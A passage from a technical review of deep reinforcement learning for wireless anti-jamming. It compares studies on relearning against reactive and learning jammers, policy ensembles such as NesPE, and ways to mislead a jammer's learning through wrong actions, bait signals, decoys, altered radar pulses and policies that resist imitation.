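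The task is easier than it looks from these numbers, because the best policy is just to stay slightly below the lower threshold. With the published settings, a radio that followed this policy perfectly would average about 1.91, so the learning radio came within 5% of the maximum even though it had to explore. The full-power radio is a very weak comparison because it triggers the jammer in every slot. A radio that always transmitted at a power of 0.19 would never trigger the jammer and would average 1.54 without any learning, but its designer would have to know the threshold.

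The learning radio's advantage was smaller when the fixed radio had a better chance. With a choice of modulation as well as power, the learning radio totalled 37,054 and the fixed one 12,060. With two channels, the totals were 43,737 and 22,195. The learning radio's two-channel total fell to 39,440 when it had to judge the situation from received power instead of a clear record of hits.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches Against Jammers with Unequal Sweeping Probability Attacks*, simulate jammers that search for the user. A sweeping jammer attacks one channel per slot, without repeating any during a sweep. It is more likely to start with the strongest channels, which the user would prefer. Once it finds the user, it stays until the user hops away, then begins a new sweep. Other jammers move at random. Each hop carries a 2-bit penalty for the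 user, so constant hopping is a poor strategy.

The researchers compared Q-learning, a DQN and a double DQN. Q-learning works like a DQN but keeps its estimates of each action's value in a table. A DQN tends to overestimate these values because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often too high. A double DQN reduces this error by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another. All three settled within 10,000 slots, at the following rates in bits per channel use.

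| Channels and jammers | Q-learning | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 channels, 2 jammers | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 64 channels, 8 jammers | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| 128 channels, 8 jammers | 5.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

With 256 channels and eight jammers, the double DQN reached 9.3 bits, close to the roughly 10 bits that the best channel carries without jamming. These jammers react to the user, but they draw their channels from probabilities set in advance and never learn which channels the user usually picks.

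Several users can also relearn together against a jammer of this kind. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulated ten pairs of radios that share 10, 8 or 4 channels with one reactive jammer. They used QMIX, which trains the users jointly and then lets each one act alone. Each user estimates the value of its own actions, and during training a separate network combines these estimates into one value for the team. The team value never falls when a user's estimate rises, which makes it easier to determine how much each user contributed to the shared reward.

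In a simplified version without fading, the calculated best result with four channels has three users transmitting at full power on the free channels, one transmitting just below the jammer's threshold on the fourth, and the other six staying silent. Silence is therefore the right choice for most users when there are too few channels. The learned policies came close to the calculated maximum when channels were plentiful, but fell further short with four. In a version with fading, where distant users could share a channel, the learned policies did over 50% better than two simpler methods for ten pairs on four channels.

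QMIX might have prevented the collapse in the 2021 study, since it is designed to handle shared credit. But its network for combining estimates also receives the jammer's state during training, which a real jammer would not disclose. Abolhassani and colleagues leave learning jammers for future work.

### When relearning works

The table sets these studies beside the spectrum-prediction experiment of Zhang and colleagues, in which the jammer learned at different speeds.

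| Study | How the jammer changes | What the jammer observes | Result of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagduyu and colleagues | Switches threshold and channel by fixed rules | Power on one channel | Recovery within a small number of episodes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Searches with preset probabilities | Whether it has hit the user | Stable rate within 10,000 slots |
| Abolhassani and colleagues | Switches threshold and channel by fixed rules | Total power on one channel | Close to the maximum if channels are plentiful |
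| Zhang and colleagues | Learns at different speeds | The whole band and the receiver's replies | 95% of possible throughput if the jammer's policy is frozen, 70% if it updates as often as the user |
| Wang and colleagues | Learns throughout the attack | The sum rate, and all four channels when listening | Oscillation, then collapse |

A jammer with fixed rules may respond to everything the user does, but it responds to the same behaviour in the same way each time. What the user has learned therefore stays true, and more training brings the user closer to the best response. If the jammer also learns, the user's old experience becomes misleading, and this happens sooner when the jammer learns faster.

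What the jammer can observe affects how fast it learns and how easily the user can hide. A jammer that senses only power can miss a low-power transmission, but one that overhears the sum rate detects when data is getting past it.

A learning jammer isn't enough to cause a collapse, though. The user in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not collapse even against the fastest-learning jammer. That user was alone, was rewarded only for its own link and had to transmit on some channel, whereas the two users in the 2021 experiment shared a reward and could choose not to transmit. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the collapse may have as much to do with how the users learned as with the jammer.

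### An ensemble for each side

Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar returned to the problem in *Robust Network Slicing* (2023), with a larger network and a different ensemble. They simulated five base stations serving 30 moving users on 16 channels. In network slicing, a base station divides its capacity among requests with different needs. A request that finishes in time earns a reward equal to the amount of data, and one that fails receives a penalty of the same size.

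Here the jammer knows less than in 2021. It does not overhear how well the users are doing. It alternates between listening for one slot and jamming up to eight channels in the next. It can't observe the channels while it jams, so it estimates their use from the power it measured just before and after. The more closely the channels it jams match this estimate, the higher its reward.

This jammer lowered the average reward from 19.47 to 9.16 and the share of completed requests from 93% to 74%. A jammer that attacked the channels it had last heard in use lowered the reward only to 14.82. Even one that knew the strength of every channel did less damage than the learned jammer, lowering the reward to 11.03. These figures were measured after the base stations had adapted to the attack. Relearning did not collapse this time, but it left the base stations with less than half of their old reward.

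The new defence, NesPE (Nash-equilibrium-supervised policy ensemble), trains five policies together. The base stations keep a table of each policy's average reward under five classes of conditions, which stand in for the jammer's hidden choices. In every slot, they calculate the equilibrium probabilities for this table and use them to draw a policy at random. The 2021 defence instead used each policy for 90,000 slots in a fixed order.

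To keep the policies different, NesPE trains each policy $e$ with a modified reward:

$$R(e,t)=u(t)-\zeta\sum_{e'\neq e}\sigma_{e'}(t)\,\rho(e,e',t).$$

Here $u(t)$ is the ordinary reward, $\sigma_{e'}(t)$ is the probability of using another policy $e'$, and $\rho(e,e',t)$ is the number of channels that both policies would choose. The factor $\zeta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the base stations use one policy 70% of the time and another 20% of the time. For a third policy that shares three channels with the first and one with the second, the sum is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. Training therefore pushes rarely used policies away from the channels that popular ones choose, but improves popular policies mainly on the ordinary reward. If one policy is best whatever the jammer does, the method should settle on it alone.

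Wang and colleagues gave the jammer an ensemble too, with two policies. The table shows the average reward and the share of completed requests.

| Jammer | Victims with one policy | Victims with NesPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90 (94.8%) | 20.08 (95.2%) |
| One policy, same power as the base stations | 10.09 (73.7%) | 14.96 (84.9%) |
| NesPE, same power | 9.68 (72.6%) | 12.22 (78.8%) |
| One policy, a million times the power | 3.58 (58.8%) | 11.15 (76.5%) |
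| NesPE, a million times the power | 2.25 (55.4%) | 11.33 (76.8%) |

Unlike the orthogonal policies, this ensemble does not reduce reward when there is no attack. It recovered about half of the reward lost to a jammer with one policy, but only a quarter when the jammer also had an ensemble.

The ensemble helped most against the very powerful jammer, where it multiplied the reward by about three or more. This jammer transmits in every second slot on at most half of the band, and its extra power has no effect on the channels it leaves alone.

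Small differences between methods mean little here, because repeating a test can apparently shift the result by almost a point. The same jammer with one policy left the victims with a score of 9.16 in the first experiment and 10.09 in the second. Against the NesPE jammer at normal power, NesPE scored 12.22 and two older ensemble methods scored 11.36 and 11.23, so NesPE's lead is about as large as the difference between the two runs.

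The simulations can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the contest converges to the Nash equilibrium over all possible ensembles, where no new jammer could do more damage. The victims calculate their probabilities from five classes of measured data rates, not from the jammer's actual options, so an attack that those classes don't distinguish could still exploit them. The jammer also had only two policies. A stronger test would fix the victims' finished ensemble and train new jammers against it, with more policies and from several random starts.

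## Misleading the jammer's learning

The rotation of eight saved networks in the 2021 study may have worked because it gradually ruined the jammer's own network. Other research groups have tried to mislead jammers deliberately. A learning jammer depends on what it can observe, so a radio can take wrong actions on purpose while the jammer collects examples, send fake signals as bait, or shape its real signals so that the jammer's network misreads them. Random channel choice under PID control also confuses the jammer to some extent, but these three methods target specific weaknesses in how it learns or reacts.

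### Wrong actions in the most predictable slots

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) simulates a transmitter and a jammer on a single channel. A background source also uses the channel, in bursts that neither can predict exactly. The transmitter measures the power on the channel at the start of each slot, and sends a message if a neural network classifies the channel as idle from the last ten measurements. Over 500 slots without a jammer, 383 messages got through, or 0.766 per slot.

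The jammer uses ten of its own power readings to predict whether an acknowledgement will follow. It trains once, on 500 recorded slots, whereas Wang's jammer learns by trial and reward. After training, it jams whenever it predicts an acknowledgement. This cut the throughput to 0.050.

In a small share of slots, the transmitter defends itself by doing the opposite of what its own network recommends, staying silent on an idle channel or transmitting on a busy one. The jammer's training data then include examples such as a clearly idle channel with no acknowledgement. Researchers call this poisoning the training data, a technique that attackers normally use against their victims.

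The transmitter takes its wrong actions in the slots where its network is most confident, because they mislead the jammer most there. The network gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 and treats the channel as idle if the score is below 0.25. A score close to 0 or 1 means the network is confident, which makes the transmitter's next move easy to predict.

Erpek and colleagues trained a new jammer for each share of wrong actions, on data that contained those actions. They also tested the defence against two jammers that don't learn. One jams when it senses enough power on the channel, and the other jams half of the slots at random.

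| Wrong actions | Successful messages that the learning jammer fails to predict | Throughput, learning jammer | Throughput, sensing jammer | Throughput, random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.383 |
| 10% | 17.5% | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 33.9% | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.268 |
| 40% | 35.8% | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 39.0% | 0.170 | 0.084 | 0.192 |

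The best result, with wrong actions in 20% of slots, is more than four times the undefended throughput but only 28% of the throughput without a jammer. Beyond 20%, the jammer's predictions hardly get any worse, while the transmitter keeps losing good slots. The last column isolates this loss, because a random jammer can't be misled. Its figures fall in proportion to the share of wrong actions, so using the 20% setting when nobody is jamming would probably reduce throughput from 0.766 to about 0.61.

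The sensing jammer reduces the defended transmitter's throughput more than the learning jammer does, so an attacker who noticed the defence could switch to sensing and hold the throughput to 0.120. If the transmitter must commit to one setting and the attacker may pick any of the three jammers, the best setting in the table is 10%, which guarantees a throughput of 0.124.

Erpek and colleagues instead let the transmitter search for the best share of wrong actions. It tries one share for 500 slots, measures its throughput and moves towards shares that give higher throughput. It ended at 20% against the learning jammer and at zero against the other two. The search took about ten rounds, or 5,000 slots, so it works only if the attacker changes method less often than that.

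A radio can falsify the feedback instead of its actions. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a jammer that attacks a base station in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021). The jammer learns which blocks of the station's capacity to attack by counting negative acknowledgements, the short messages with which users report a failed transmission. It can recognise these messages by their length and timing without decoding them. One defence manipulates the messages so that the jammer can't rely on them. Another adds randomness to the base station's decisions, and a third stops the base station's own learning during an attack. Shi and colleagues found that adding randomness worked better than either of the others, and that a combination worked best.

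### Fake transmissions as bait

False training data have little effect on a reactive jammer, which attacks any signal it detects. But the jammer has to respond before it can determine whether the signal carries a message. *DeepFake* (Van Huynh, Hoang and colleagues, 2020) describes a transmitter that exploits this by sending a short fake signal at the start of a slot, listening for the jammer's response, and then deciding how to use the rest of the slot.

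The transmitter is a low-power device with a battery that holds ten units of energy. It collects one unit from surrounding radio signals in half of the slots and uses one unit to send each packet. A slot has room for four packets, but the bait uses one unit of energy and leaves room for only three.

| Jammer's response to the bait | What the transmitter can do next |
|---|---|
| No attack | Send three packets |
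| Attack at 4 watts | Collect two units of energy, reflect one packet, or send two packets at a lower rate |
| Attack at 10 watts | Collect three units, reflect two packets, or send one at a lower rate |
| Attack at 15 watts | Collect four units or reflect three packets |

The transmitter reflects a packet using ambient backscatter. It switches its antenna between absorbing the jammer's signal to send a 0 and reflecting it to the receiver to send a 1. This takes hardly any energy because the jammer supplies the radio wave, and a stronger attack makes the reflected signal easier to read.

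A DRL agent learns when to use the bait and how to respond. It uses a dueling network, which estimates how good the situation is separately from how much each action adds. The agent found the best policy in about 40,000 training steps, while an ordinary DQN had not found it after 100,000.

Van Huynh and colleagues report up to 20 times the throughput of a transmitter that never uses bait. A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows why the gain is so large. In the standard setting, the jammer attacks 80% of the signals it hears. Without bait, the transmitter collects enough energy to send half a packet per slot, and the jammer destroys 80% of what it sends, leaving 0.1 packets per slot. With bait in every slot, the transmitter can collect energy in about half of the attacked slots, reflect packets in the rest, and transmit normally when the jammer doesn't attack, for an average of about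 1.3 packets per slot.

Most of this gain depends on the jammer recharging the battery. If the transmitter always had enough energy, bait would triple its average from 0.8 packets to about 2.4. Bait would then be worthwhile only if the jammer attacked more than about 31% of signals, because the transmitter gives up a packet each time it sends bait and the jammer doesn't attack.

This also explains why, in the simulations, the transmitter's throughput fell slightly as the jammer's average power rose from 1 to 4 watts, then increased at higher powers. At high power, the transmitter gained more from the jammer's signal than it lost to it. The transmitter doesn't need to bait a jammer that jams all the time, because it can already collect or reflect the signal. *Protecting Multi-function Wireless Systems From Jammers with Backscatter Assistance* (Ismail, Niyato and colleagues, 2021) extends the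 method to devices that combine communication with radar, and reports that misleading the jammer kept it from attacking continuously.

A separate device can also send the fake signals. Costa and Sagduyu (2024), in *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming*, placed a decoy where the jammer would hear it better than the real transmitter. The jammer uses a neural network to detect signals and has a limited average power, so the more often it responds, the weaker each attack has to be. The transmitter was active in 60% of slots, and having the decoy transmit in the rest reduced the power of each attack by only about 4%. The reduction would have been 40% if the jammer had detected every signal and never jammed an empty slot. The effect may have been small because false alarms were already making the jammer transmit in many empty slots.

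Decoys might also work on reactive jammers that change their behaviour after an attack. The jammer in Sagduyu and colleagues' simulations becomes less sensitive in the slot after it has jammed, so a decoy in one slot could let the victim transmit at higher power in the next without being detected. Aissou and colleagues' jammer has to search for the new channel whenever the victim hops away, and a decoy on the old channel might delay that search. Neither group simulated these uses of decoys.

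### Signals that the jammer's network misreads

In their 2026 radar study, Zhang and colleagues attack the jammer's decisions rather than its training. The radar alters its own pulses so that the jammer's DRL policy selects poor actions. The radar computes these changes using a surrogate model trained on records of the jammer's behaviour.

The surrogate's gradients show which changes to a pulse would most disturb the jammer's choice. The radar adjusts the pulse in steps that start large and get smaller so that the search converges. After each step, it moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. For example, if the hardware allowed pulses of 10 to 20 microseconds and a step produced 22, the radar would use 20.

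The abstract reports better radar detection but gives no figures, so the method can't be ranked against the 0.216 that Erpek's group achieved. It also describes training that aligns the surrogate's parameters with the jammer's. The altered pulses work only if both networks make similar mistakes, so it matters how closely a radar can match those parameters without access to the jammer.

### Policies that resist copying

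The radio might instead choose a policy that is hard to learn from. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, tested this idea outside radio, on an agent that must reach one corner of a 10 × 10 grid. They trained two policies that both reach the corner but mislead anyone who copies them. For each trip, the agent picks one of the two at random and follows it to the end. An observer sees every move but doesn't know which policy made it.

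The protection works against behaviour cloning, in which the observer learns how often the agent takes each action in each position. The resulting copy mixes the two policies. For example, on a ring of 20 squares with the goal opposite the start, one policy might always go clockwise and the other always anticlockwise, and each would arrive in 10 steps. A copy that has seen both directions equally often on every square chooses either direction with equal probability at each step, so it needs 100 steps on average.

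Zhan and colleagues find such policies by training the pair to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{pair}}] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{copy}}],$$

where $R_{\text{pair}}$ is the total reward of the real agent, $R_{\text{copy}}$ is that of the copy, and $\beta$ sets how much the agent will sacrifice to spoil the copy. No copy exists during training, so they simulate one by redrawing the policy at every step instead of once per trip.

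Each step subtracts 1 point. The protected pair averaged −16.24 and its copy −44.27, although the copy had learned from a million steps. Two ordinary policies of about the same quality offered no protection, averaging −16.74 while their copy averaged −16.67. In exchange for protection, the protected pair takes a longer route than the best possible policy, which averages about −9.

The result doesn't transfer directly to jamming. The copy fails because its errors accumulate, with every wrong turn on the ring taking it further from the goal. A jammer only needs to predict the next channel. If it used the same mixture to guess the agent's next square, it would be right half the time. Two policies that visit different channels in this way would give a radio about as much protection as choosing between two good channels by tossing a fair coin.

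### Jammers that filter their data or start again

These defences make very different demands on the defender.

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Erpek and colleagues: wrong actions | A confidence score for each decision | About a fifth of its throughput when nobody is jamming |
| Van Huynh and colleagues: bait | Circuits that collect energy and reflect signals | One unit of energy and about a quarter of the slot |
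| Zhang and colleagues: altered pulses | Records of the jammer's behaviour and control over the pulse settings | Some freedom in choosing pulses |
| Zhan and colleagues: policies that resist copying | Joint training of the policies against a simulated observer | Routes about 80% longer than the best ones |

None of the four studies reports a test against a jammer that allows for false data, or one that withdraws and relearns, so the following assessment is based on how each method works.

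Erpek's defence fails if the jammer has kept a network from before the defence began. In the 500-slot test, 25 messages got through against that network. Skipping some idle slots can only reduce that number, and messages sent on a busy channel mostly fail anyway. The transmitter's throughput would therefore stay at about 0.050 or below, provided the jammer's readings depend on the background traffic and not on the transmitter. Wang and colleagues' jammer already reloads its original policy after each pause, and the same practice would defeat this defence.

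The transmitter could keep the jammer from ever seeing clean data by acting wrongly from the start. But the jammer could then ignore the missing acknowledgements and jam every slot in which the channel looks idle. At the 20% setting, the reported success rates imply that in about 80 of the 100 wrong actions, the transmitter stayed silent in an idle slot. The jammer would waste power in those 80 slots but miss hardly any messages. The simulated jammer didn't do this because its training gave wasted attacks as much weight as missed messages. Poisoning is therefore more promising against a jammer that has to save power or avoid notice.

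Relearning from new data doesn't help the jammer while the defender keeps taking wrong actions, even if it relearns quickly. Erpek's jammer can train on 10 real readings and 500 synthetic ones generated by a second network that imitates the real data. This cuts the time to prepare the data from 500 seconds to 33. But if some of the 10 real readings are misleading, the synthetic ones will reproduce the error.

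False feedback faces a similar problem, because some jammers expect their feedback to be unreliable. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2024) trains a jammer to attack a 5G-based system when it can't perfectly observe whether its attacks succeed, and examines how it adapts. This jammer might still be vulnerable to deliberately false feedback, because accidental errors are easier to average out than errors that the victim places where they do the most harm.

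To avoid being fooled by the fake signal, a jammer could ignore the first quarter of each slot and attack only signals that last longer. The transmitter would detect no jamming after its fake signal, start to send, and lose its three packets. It could respond by sending one real packet in the first quarter, which a waiting jammer would miss. Each side would then have to vary its behaviour. Van Huynh and colleagues' jammer attacks with fixed probabilities, and they leave learning jammers for future work. Their results suggest that a learning jammer would use moderate power, since the transmitter did worst at about 4 watts. Pausing would help the jammer only if it then attacked in a new pattern, which the transmitter might need tens of thousands of steps to learn.

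A jammer may find Zhang's altered pulses hard to filter out, because every pulse stays within the radar's normal range. Retraining on the altered pulses is a better reply, because the jammer can then learn the right response to them. Once it does, the radar's surrogate no longer matches the jammer's policy. The radar would have to record new demonstrations and train again, perhaps after each of the jammer's pauses.

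Zhan and colleagues also tried a stronger observer, which used a recurrent network to infer from the moves so far which policy was in use. In preliminary tests, the copy then did nearly as well as the original pair, even where the pair had sacrificed much of its own performance. On the ring, a single move reveals the direction. Wang's jammer also bases its choices on a record of past slots, so it has the kind of memory that removed the protection. A radio could keep that record from revealing its current policy by choosing a policy at random again in every slot, as long as both policies still work when mixed.
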